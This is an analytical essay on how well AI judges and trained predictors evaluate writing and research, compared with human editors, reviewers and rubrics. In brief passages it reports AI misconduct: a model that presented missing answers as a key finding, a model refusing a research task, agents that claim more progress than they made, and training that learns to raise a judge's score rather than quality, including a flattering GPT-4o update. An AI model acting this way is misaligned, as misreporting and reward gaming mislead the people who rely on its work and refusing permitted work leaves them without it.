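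Two people read texts that scored highly with the trained model but not on the criteria, and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty, but found it hard to describe these properties further. Novelty is especially hard to capture in a rubric because it depends on what else people have written. The trained model was trained on thousands of other texts from the same field, while the judge applying the criteria read one text at a time.

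### Crowds, fashion and luck

The articulability gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Criteria were best at matching the choices of experts who picked a few winners and worst at matching crowd votes. Spangher and colleagues think this fits Collins's account, in which large groups develop shared norms that nobody has written down.

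Juries may also be easier to match because they expect to defend their choices, so they favour work they can give reasons for. A small gap can simply mean that nothing predicts the decision well. The researchers found no gap for one annual list of the best very short stories, but their best predictor scored only about 0.6.

Crowd votes also reflect things other than quality, as the Music Lab experiment showed for songs. A trained model can learn these and appear to have learned taste. In academic papers, Spangher and colleagues found that fashionable vocabulary helped predict citations and that grammatical slips typical of non-native writers helped predict acceptance decisions. In public comments on proposed regulations, a writer's stated credentials helped predict whether the agency responded. On a mathematics site, an answer's position on the page helped predict its votes. These features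 reflect fashion, status and timing, and an AI judge trained on such records might mark down a good paper because of grammatical slips.

The researchers corrected for these features where they found them. In the harshest test, they took 13 tasks and removed from the trained model's scores everything that a simple linear formula could predict from the suspect features. The model still scored higher than the written criteria on only three tasks. On story votes, its score fell from 0.792 to 0.737, above the criteria's 0.665. It also stayed ahead on citations, and on the third task it led by just 0.005. On paper acceptance, its score fell from 0.777 to 0.654, below the criteria's 0.668.

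This correction can also remove real quality, as adjusting chatbot votes for length can. The researchers therefore treat the other ten results as uninformative about the gap rather than as evidence against it. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for an articulability gap is much stronger for votes on stories than for the acceptance of papers.

### Choosing by the criteria alone

A gap in prediction scores matters to an editor only if it changes which work she picks. In 16 tasks, the texts came in natural groups, such as stories written for the same prompt, and people had favoured some over others. Spangher and colleagues checked how often each predictor's top choice in a group was one that people had favoured. The trained model did better than the criteria in 13 of the 16 tasks. Its advantage was about 17 percentage points for citations, 11 for paper acceptance and 6 for story votes.

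They then looked at texts by three small language models, which wrote 18 candidates for each prompt. The two predictors ranked these along with texts by people. The trained model's top choice came, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top choice came at only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The more a developer selects for written criteria, the more the selection loses of what people prefer but haven't written down, whereas selecting with the trained model loses less of what the criteria reward.

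Part of that asymmetry comes from the design, because the trained model had access to the criteria scores, but the criteria didn't use anything the model had learned. The researchers also didn't ask people which of the AI-written texts they preferred. They only ranked finished texts, so they haven't shown that training a model on criteria would make its writing worse.

The rankings do suggest what might be lost. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with strong escalation and payoff. The trained model favoured a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Across 7,236 AI-written stories, the criteria rewarded escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The invented AI judge that chose the tidy widow story seems closer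 to the criteria, and the editor seems closer to the trained model. Training a judge on her past choices might capture her taste better than writing it a longer rubric.

### The better predictor is also an AI

People who think human judgement is irreplaceable can cite the articulability gap as evidence that rubrics miss part of what people value. But the researchers measured the gap with Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model far smaller than the leading ones, which they trained on the texts and outcomes. Everything in the gap is something this model learned to predict from examples, so the gap is also evidence that a machine can judge by more than written rules.

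If only humans can detect some part of taste, the trained model couldn't predict it. The study can't identify such a part, because it groups whatever the model failed to predict with random noise and individual quirks. It also has almost no human predictors for comparison. The closest comparison comes from a check on peer review, in which half of a paper's reviewers predicted the conference's decision with a score of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the trained model. But the conference based its decisions partly on those reviewers' recommendations, which gave them an advantage unrelated to taste.

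*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared people with trained models. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members read summaries of the research questions of 120 management papers and guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. Their majority verdict was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Eleven leading AI models from early 2026, working from written criteria, averaged 31.1%. A small model trained on 4,479 other papers and their journals reached 59.2%.

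The comparison favours the trained models in two ways. The editors had not practised on thousands of labelled summaries, and the summaries left out the methods and results that editors normally rely on. The leading models also scored low partly because they used the four tiers poorly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put 87% of the papers in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two papers had appeared in the better journal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77% of the time without special training, and a model trained on the records was right 84% of the time. Training therefore helped much less than it did with the four tiers. Gong and colleagues treat a journal's tier as a stand-in for quality, so a model that predicts the tier may be learning a field's habits as well as its good judgement.

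Spangher and colleagues nevertheless speculate that AI may never surpass humans at tasks such as creative writing. They argue that stating some shared meanings would destroy them, and that the person behind the words sometimes matters more than the words. Their example, a genuine love letter, comes from Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, who think no fixed rule can describe how to write one because people keep changing what such a letter involves.

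The example better supports a claim about who can write a love letter than one about who can recognize a good one. If a love letter must come from someone in love, an AI that isn't in love can't write one, however good its sentences are. But it might still predict which of two letters will move the recipient. Its training would go out of date as customs change, but so does the knowledge of a person who loses touch with a group, and new examples could help both.

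The researchers observed only that one kind of predictor beat another, and they say the gaps don't prove tacit knowledge as a person holds it. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might put into words something that the automatic searches missed. Experts' comments could help find what is missing. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that starts with a draft rubric, uses it to predict what an expert would write in the margin of a document, and revises it when the predictions are wrong.

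### Teaching a model how experts reason

An expert can also explain her choices one at a time, without trying to produce general criteria. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, adopted this method after a rubric didn't work. The rubric divided literary quality into six dimensions, each of those into two or three smaller ones, and some of those again. Their annotators could tell that a paragraph did not work as a whole but couldn't assign the fault to any one dimension. When they had to choose one, their scores misrepresented what they thought.

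Zou and Xu argue that adding up separate scores for each dimension of quality ignores how the dimensions affect each other. A flat tone may suit a numb narrator but ruin a comic one, so no fixed number of points for a flat tone can be right for both.

In *BC Protocol* (2026), Zou and Xu replaced the rubric with conversations. An expert talks through one of her decisions with a questioner, who asks about steps she has skipped because they seem obvious to her. The researchers then turn the recording into a written chain of reasoning. An hour of talk yields about 10 to 20 examples, and they used roughly 100 to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

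Their test relies on a definition of literary quality from *Calibrated Surprise* (2026):

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) measures how surprising a passage is on its own, and H(X|Y) measures how surprising it remains once the context is known, including the author's intention, the audience and how the world works. A cliché scores low because it isn't surprising on its own. A random image scores low because the context doesn't make it less surprising. A good choice scores high because it is unexpected in general but seems almost inevitable in context.

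Zou and Xu gave the model 20 pairs of options for a decision in a story, one better than the other, and measured how much higher the better one scored. The average gap rose from 14.4 before training to 23.9 after. Training made no clear difference on 20 factual pairs.

The evidence is thin, with only twenty pairs. Zou and Xu tested the model at seven points in its training and reported the one with the strongest statistical result. At five of the seven, the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. No human readers checked whether the model now judged stories better. After training, the model also gave a lower probability to the real next passages of published stories, which Zou and Xu attribute to a general narrowing of its predictions.

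Gong and colleagues found that reasoning in words was less effective than learning from outcomes. Their model rewarded for reasoning its way to the right journal tier reached 40.3%, while those trained directly on the answers reached 55% to 59%. This doesn't conflict with Zou and Xu's result, because their model learned from experts' reasoning, while Gong's produced its own. A direct test would be to train one model on an editor's choices alone and another on the same choices with her explanations, then see which better predicts her decisions about new stories.

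Even if explanations helped, they would probably leave something out. Zou and Xu deliberately excluded reactions such as "this sentence doesn't read right" because they thought these contained no reasoning for a model to learn. An editor may reject many manuscripts because of such reactions, and a model trained on her choices could still learn from those rejections.

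## Tests by use and by later results

A model trained on an editor's acceptances and rejections learns to repeat them, whether or not they were wise. To find out whether they were wise, someone has to compare them with a result that neither the editor nor the model controls. This is easy in some fields. If a programmer thinks a bug fix will work and an AI judge predicts that it won't, the programmer can run the program to see.

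The result settles the argument only if both sides accepted it beforehand as a sign of quality. If the repair works, the AI judge's defenders may still object that the code is too tangled for anyone to maintain. By then it is hard to tell whether that is a fair objection or an excuse. If the two sides had agreed at the start to count the hours the next programmer needs to change the code, the test would have covered this problem. They should also agree on when to check the result, because a repair can work for a month and then fail. Neither judge should be able to influence the outcome. For example, if a foundation gives extra money to the proposal it ranked first, the money will probably help that proposal do well.

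### Work that an employer would accept

A chart or a research plan can be tested by seeing whether someone who needs it would use it, which is the closest equivalent to running a program. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed trying AI models on tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the trial as the models improve. Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher, tried this on his own job in February 2026, and AI failed every task.

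In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from across the organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

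*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected the same work from an employee or sent it back for revision. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Raising the limit and rerunning the experiment would show whether the models could answer, so nobody needs taste to settle that disagreement.

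*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The benchmarks did not show a difference that mattered to people who might use the work. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the main findings.

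The statement that no model met the standard could mislead, because Epoch removes tasks that models can do, so the test can keep producing failures however good the models become. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart task from the October test when Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The chart task is also the clearest test by use in the project, because Epoch acted on the result and now partly automates that work.

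Epoch's graders belonged to the organisation that would have used the work, so they knew what each piece was for and would have had to deal with its mistakes. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects such as architecture and video, have to estimate what a client would accept by comparing the AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded in 15.8% of the index's projects, compared with 2.5% for the best model at the index's launch.

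But Epoch's staff also set the standard, and the jobs in question were theirs. When models rated their own output above human work that Epoch considered better, Epoch was well placed to know what it needed, but it had no independent result to show that its graders were right. It could get such a result for some of the work. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, made a chart crowded with information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Researchers could show each chart to a different group of readers for ten seconds, then ask them questions about its content. If the crowded chart's readers answered more questions correctly, the designer would have to reconsider, at least if both sides had agreed that a chart's purpose is to inform.

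### Research taste in hours of computing

Researchers often say a colleague has taste when her experiments tend to be worth running. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they measure the last two. If two people reach equally good answers to the same problem but one uses half as much computing, she has chosen better experiments.

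Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, each with a numerical score. A person or a model described experiments in words, one at a time. A separate AI agent wrote the code, ran each experiment and reported the results. They used the same agent throughout, so programming skill gave nobody an advantage, and they did not tell it whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

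Their measure is

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach it

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker attempt's final score. The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach that score divided by the time the model took. Suppose both work for 40 hours. If the expert does worse, and the model reached the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

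Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favoured the experts, because their figure comes from the best human attempt on each problem, while the model's is an average over six attempts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. However, Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. A model's multiplier also often varied widely from problem to problem, so a different set of problems might have given a very different average.

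This is direct evidence against the detection claim for one part of research. The final score measured how much an experiment had helped, so nobody had to judge whether it was clever. But in the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts were better at checking whether an improvement was luck. They first measured how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

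Real problems rarely come with a score. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5, and the models' multipliers fell by about half. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without the scores.

The study also looked for original ideas. An AI labeller checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature, and it found none in the experts' submissions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for inventing something new to be worthwhile. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test, in which AI agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempt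 produced 15% of the improvement that the human technique did. The article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is a good reason to measure the improvement instead of relying on the agents' own claims.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which many scientists would consider the most important part of taste. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared research by AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The choice of a question can't be checked against a score after 40 hours. It may take years to find out whether answering the question was useful, and by then other people's decisions to work on it will have affected how useful it turned out to be.

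### Two committees for the same papers

Human judges of research have faced a similar test. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

The committees disagreed on a larger share of the papers they accepted. Suppose each accepted a quarter of the papers, or about 41. If they disagreed on 43, each accepted about 21 that the other rejected, roughly half its list. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) puts the expected overlap between the two lists at 38% to 64%, compared with 25% if the committees had chosen at random. Random committees would have disagreed on about 62 papers, so kappa is about 0.31. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's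 expert readers agreed more closely than that when they judged short passages of fiction. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half the accepted papers would again have been different with another committee.

If each paper had one right decision, the committees' disagreements in 2014 prove, without any outside standard, that they made at least 43 mistakes between them, though not which committee made each one. But many papers may have had no single right decision, like the borderline stories in the magazine's survey.

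Reviewers' scores can be checked against later citations as well as against each other. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the chairs of the 2014 conference found that higher scores did not go with more citations among the papers they had accepted. They also traced where 680 rejected papers eventually appeared, and among those, higher scores did go with more citations. The chairs concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at telling which of the good ones would matter.

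Acceptance draws attention to a paper, so accepted papers might be cited more even if the committees had chosen badly. The chairs avoided this problem by analysing accepted and rejected papers separately. But accepted papers mostly had high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any link with citations harder to find. The reviewers may therefore have been somewhat better at judging good papers than the result suggests.

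Citations can also test whether hiding authors' names helps, which the experiments with labels on stories left open. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* describes a study of 1,051 articles in 28 economics journals. Journals whose reviewers knew the authors' names were more likely to publish papers that few people later cited, even after allowing for journal quality and article length. This suggests that the names misled reviewers more than they informed them. But the study only compared existing journals, and those that hide names may differ in other ways.

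### Predicting success before it happens

The fairest contest would have people and AI models predict the success of the same work before anyone knows the result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) came close to this. Human experts and a specially trained AI system compared pairs of ideas for solving the same problem in AI research and predicted which idea had worked better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, when guessing would be right half the time. The system was also less prone than people to favour recent ideas. The researchers couldn't rule out that it relied on superficial clues, but it also did well on unpublished ideas, including some that AI had generated.

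The experts may have had taste and still done poorly, because they had to choose from a description, whereas a researcher normally tries an idea on a small scale and drops it if it looks hopeless. But grant reviewers also work mostly from descriptions and make much the same kind of prediction.

Predicting influence seems to be harder than predicting whether an experiment will work. In December 2025, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* reported that leading models were poor at ranking papers by how quickly they would gather citations, and that summaries of each paper's methods hardly helped. Those models are now out of date, and the small model that Spangher and colleagues trained on citation records later predicted citations well, though it wasn't compared with people. Any study of published papers also has to make sure that the outcome isn't already available to the model, since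 a paper's introduction often discusses its results and the model may have learned during training which papers became famous.

Researchers can avoid these problems by using proposals that nobody has carried out, but then they have no results to check judgements against. Anthropic used such proposals in TASTE and measured agreement with researchers instead. Carrying out both proposals in even 20 of TASTE's 92 pairs would allow the researchers' judgements to be checked as well as the models'.

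### Luck, promotion and work that leaves no result

A good choice can turn out badly by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the effect of chance by running 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. The scores varied enough that even a perfect forecaster would have had an average error of about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of about three-fifths of that change. The best models closed about half the gap between these two errors.

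Luck makes the better judge harder to identify. Suppose an AI judge picks the better proposal in 80% of its disputes with a human reviewer, but the worse proposal gets the better result in 30% of pairs. The AI judge's choice will get the better result in only 62% of disputes (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). With the same 5% limit and 80% power as in the test on disputed pairs of stories, researchers would need about 134 disputes to detect the difference, compared with about 20 without luck. A single spectacular success, such as an early bet on a company that became famous, is very weak evidence of an investor's judgement.

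Promotion is harder to correct for, because adding more cases doesn't remove its effect. Citations probably lead to more citations, as downloads led to more downloads in the Music Lab experiment, since researchers find papers through other papers that cite them. An AI judge could therefore predict citations well without identifying which papers deserved them.

Many decisions also can't be fully checked, because nobody sees how the rejected work would have done. The NeurIPS chairs could follow up rejected papers only because the authors had published them elsewhere. An organisation could test its judges by accepting a few of their rejected pieces by lottery each year and comparing how those did with the pieces the judges accepted.

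Citations also differ from a program that runs, because they record what other researchers found useful enough to mention. They replace the verdict of three reviewers with that of a larger group that had more time. For a scientific paper this is usually an improvement, since the larger group has tried to build on the work. NeurIPS has an award based on this kind of later judgement. In 2024 it went to two papers from the 2014 conference, whose reviewing committees had agreed on only about half of their choices. For a short story, other people's verdicts may be the only test available.

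### The verdict of later generations

Samuel Johnson wrote in his preface to Shakespeare (1765) that a century was commonly taken as the test of literary merit. He thought lasting esteem was the only test for works whose excellence can't be demonstrated like a theorem in geometry. He thought the test deserved some trust because, after a hundred years, the author's friends and enemies are dead, the topical allusions mean nothing to anyone, and people who still read the plays do so for pleasure. By then many readers have also compared them with other works. Time therefore removes some of the same prejudices as a blind comparison, and it provides the practice and comparison that Hume wanted from a critic.

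Judging a work after a century can still give the wrong answer, and the answer can depend on when someone looks. When Herman Melville died in 1891, few people remembered *Moby-Dick*, and critics revived it only in the 1920s. Caravaggio's reputation took much longer to recover. Most of Aeschylus's plays are lost, and nobody supposes that the seven under his name all survived because they were the best. Once a book is on school reading lists, its survival partly reflects schools' habits. Survival is therefore fairly good evidence that a work has something to offer, but weak evidence against works that disappeared.

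A magazine can't wait a century, but it could ask subscribers a year later which stories they remember, without giving them a list. If they could describe the unfinished ending of the widow story and had forgotten the tidy one, the editor would have better evidence than any rating they gave on the evening they read it. Readers may also remember a story because it was unpleasant or absurd, so the magazine should ask whether they were glad to have read it.

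Johnson's test has a further difficulty for AI judges, because readers in 2126 will have grown up with writing by AI models and with books that AI judges helped to select. If those readers agree with the AI judges of 2026, that may be because the judges were right or because the judges helped to form their taste.

Old books avoid that problem, but today's models were trained on text that includes later critics' opinions of them. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1900 and have it rank the novels published in 1900. Newspapers of the time preserve the reviewers' opinions, so neither judgement would be influenced by the novels' later reputations. The researchers could then compare how widely people were still reading the model's top-ranked novels and the reviewers' favourites in 2000. There may be too little digitised text from before 1900 to train a model as capable as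 current ones. In that case a win for the reviewers would prove little, since the model's weakness could explain it, while a win for the model despite that handicap would be strong evidence.

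## When to hand evaluation over to AI

Even if a model trained only on old text beat the reviewers of 1900, an editor would still have to decide how to use such a model. She could use its scores to track the quality of submissions, let it choose which stories to print, or train another model to write stories that the first one scores highly.

Each of the three claims about human judgement raises a question she has to settle first. If human responses make a story good, she has to say whose responses the AI judge should predict. For the detection claim, she needs to compare the AI judge with whoever does the job now, and a tired assistant reading the ninetieth manuscript of the week is easier to beat than a prize jury. For the authority claim, the question is whether writers and readers have good reason to want a person to decide, even if the AI judge does better in that comparison. Her answers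 may differ from one decision to the next, because an AI judge might be accurate enough to show that submissions have improved since last year but not to pick a prize winner.

### Measuring, selecting and training

An AI judge can measure the average quality of 10,000 stories without being right about any particular story. If it overrates some and underrates others at random, the errors mostly cancel out. If it overrates every story by the same amount, a comparison between two years' averages is still correct.

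The errors don't cancel when the editor wants the single best story. Suppose that

score = quality + liking

where liking is an irrelevant preference, perhaps for long sentences. It is unrelated to quality, and both vary equally from story to story, following a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 stories is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a perfect judge would choose it. The AI judge chooses the highest score instead. Scores vary more than quality does, by a factor of √2, so the highest averages about 3.5. Quality and liking contribute equally to it, so the chosen story is only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A perfect judge could have found a story that good among just 16.

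This AI judge would look respectable in most studies of agreement. Its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and it picks the better of two random stories 75% of the time. Its errors average zero across all 100 stories, but it overrates the story it scores highest by 1.8.

An average can also hide a weakness in one kind of work. Usami and colleagues tested an AI judge on 485 items, and it met their overall standard for picking the better answer. But on the 154 items about following precise instructions, with a strict prompt, it picked the answer labelled as better only 38% of the time. In medicine, Li and colleagues warn that an AI judge's errors could have serious consequences if hospitals rely on its scores to select which systems to deploy.

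Training does more harm than selection because it can produce stories that nobody would otherwise have written. An editor choosing among 100 submissions gets only as much of the irrelevant feature as the writers included. A model in training tries many variations and learns to repeat whatever raises its score. If a change lowers a story's quality by 1 but raises the judge's liking by 2, the score rises by 1 and training reinforces the change. After five such changes, the score is 5 points higher even though the quality has fallen by 5. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o had a similar cause. Training on written criteria may also weaken things readers like that the criteria omit.

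The evidence that the AI judge was reliable also goes out of date during training, since people rated stories written before the model had learned what the judge scores highly. A developer therefore needs new human ratings as training proceeds. If the judge's scores keep rising while people's ratings level off or fall, the model is probably learning to get higher scores from the judge rather than to write better. An editor who only selects stories can use a simpler check and have people rate the judge's top choices mixed with other stories, without telling them which are which.

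### Testing an AI against the raters it would replace

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether an AI can replace human raters. The test measures whether the AI represents a group of raters better than one of the group's members does. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated.

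Suppose three editors and an AI judge each decide which of 100 stories are publishable. The researchers set aside one editor, Anna, and check how well her verdicts and the AI's match those of the other two. Anna and the AI do equally well on 61 stories, the AI does better on 17, and Anna does better on 22. Ties count for both, so the AI does at least as well as Anna on 78% of the stories, and she does at least as well as the AI on 83%.

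Anna scores slightly higher than the AI, but the AI can still beat her because the test subtracts an allowance from her figure to reflect the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues subtract 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. The expert allowance lowers Anna's figure to 63%, and the AI's 78% is far enough above that to make chance an unlikely explanation. The researchers then repeat the comparison, setting aside each of the other editors in turn. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the editors.

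Passing therefore means that the AI is good enough for its price, not necessarily as good as a person. The allowance is largest for experts because their time is expensive, but people often hire experts for decisions where mistakes are serious, so a hospital might reasonably set the allowance at zero.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of ratings. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of the sets, but success varied within a single task. In judging skin lesions, for example, all the models that could process images passed on colour but struggled with shape.

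Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, a judge that always predicts the majority vote scores highest on the test. An AI judge therefore loses marks for noticing a fault that most raters miss, as it would in any test of agreement with people.

In most large collections of ratings, different people rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test for these collections. It replaces one human rating of each item with the AI's and checks how much agreement among raters falls. By default, an AI passes if disagreement grows by no more than a tenth. With the standard prompt, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and with each model's best prompt they passed in 47%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, no model passed on ratings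 of persuasiveness.

One dataset of photographs came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This result is encouraging, but most people can recognise a frog in a photograph, so these raters shared few blind spots.

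An AI that answers at random can pass the test when people barely agree with each other, because there is little agreement for it to reduce. In simulations, this began when agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale like kappa's. The general readers in the contest to imitate fifty authors had a kappa of 0.08 on the prompted passages, so passing a test based on their choices would mean very little. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. They also simulated raters split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. An AI usually passed if it followed the larger group, but rarely if it followed the smaller one. Running the test within each group would show an editor which of her readers the AI judge fails to represent.

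### Correcting the total with a small human sample

An editor who needs only an overall figure can sometimes use an AI judge that is too generous, as long as people rate some of the same work. Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 stories as publishable. People also rate a random 500 of them. The AI passes 80% of those 500 and the people pass 72%, so the AI is 8 points too generous. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 stories is 80 − 8 = 72%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

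corrected rate = AI's pass rate on all items − average of (AI verdict − human verdict) on the sample

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

The people's ratings alone gave the 72%, but the AI's other verdicts can add precision. On their own, 500 human ratings have a margin of error of about 3.9 points. If the AI and the people disagree on 10% of the sample, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 2.8 points, roughly what 1,000 human ratings would give. If they disagree on 30%, the margin grows to about 4.8 points, and the editor would do better to ignore the AI. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the AI's scores less weight when they are uninformative. With very few human ratings, the correction can do worse than the ratings alone, so the paper's software requires at least 15.

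An AI judge can also make real improvements look smaller if its scores aren't corrected for its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If 40% of a model's answers are good, this judge passes 54% of all its answers. If 90% of a newer model's answers are good, the judge passes 84%, so an improvement of 50 points looks like one of 30.

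The human sample has to resemble the work being judged. If the 500 stories came from last year and many writers have since started using AI, the AI judge may overrate stories in new ways. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its own checks would not detect this kind of error.

Even a perfect correction gives only the share of the 10,000 stories that people would have passed. That equals the share of good stories only if people judge correctly, and Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human verdicts as the truth. The correction also doesn't identify which stories the AI wrongly passed. People would have failed at least 800 of the 8,000 it passed, but the editor doesn't know which ones. So the method is much better for reporting on the year's submissions than for choosing which stories to print.

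### AI reviewers and essay markers in practice

Scientific conferences have begun using AI to comment on papers, but people still make the decisions. The largest trial took place in late 2025 at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. They took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each.

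In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and thoroughness. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and overemphasised minor issues. Among committee members, 49% said the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Respondents chose whether to take part, and they knew which reviews were by AI, which may have raised or lowered their ratings.

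Two later studies examined the quality of the comments more closely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so people might have scored higher if limited to their five best. The AI reviewers also had weaknesses, such as lacking knowledge of a subfield's usual methods and losing track of long supplementary files.

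*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports a harder test. It compared 134 reviews by well-paid experts, which authors and former journal editors had rated very highly, with reviews of the same papers by Claude Opus 4.8. Another AI model and former editors of major journals judged the reviews blind. The AI reviews were rated better on every measure. Relative to their length or number of claims, they also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

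 King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

These results are strong evidence against the detection claim for one task, finding and explaining faults in a manuscript. They don't show that AI reviewers would choose better papers, because the AI reviewers didn't decide which papers to accept. AAAI is again relying only on people to make decisions for its 2027 conference. Human reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own, so that it can't influence their first opinions.

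Essay marking has gone further in handing evaluation to software. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater to check human markers. The human mark stood unless the program's mark was far from it, in which case a second person marked the essay. In 2024 the Texas Education Agency gave software a larger role by having it score written answers in state school tests, with people rescoring about a quarter of them.

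Automated marks can agree well with human marks overall and still differ from them for particular groups. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) found that the e-rater program tended to give candidates from mainland China higher marks than human markers did, and African American candidates lower ones. The comparison can't show whether the program or the markers were wrong. But a university choosing between candidates needs to know about such differences, which a single figure for agreement would hide.

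### Reasons for a human last word

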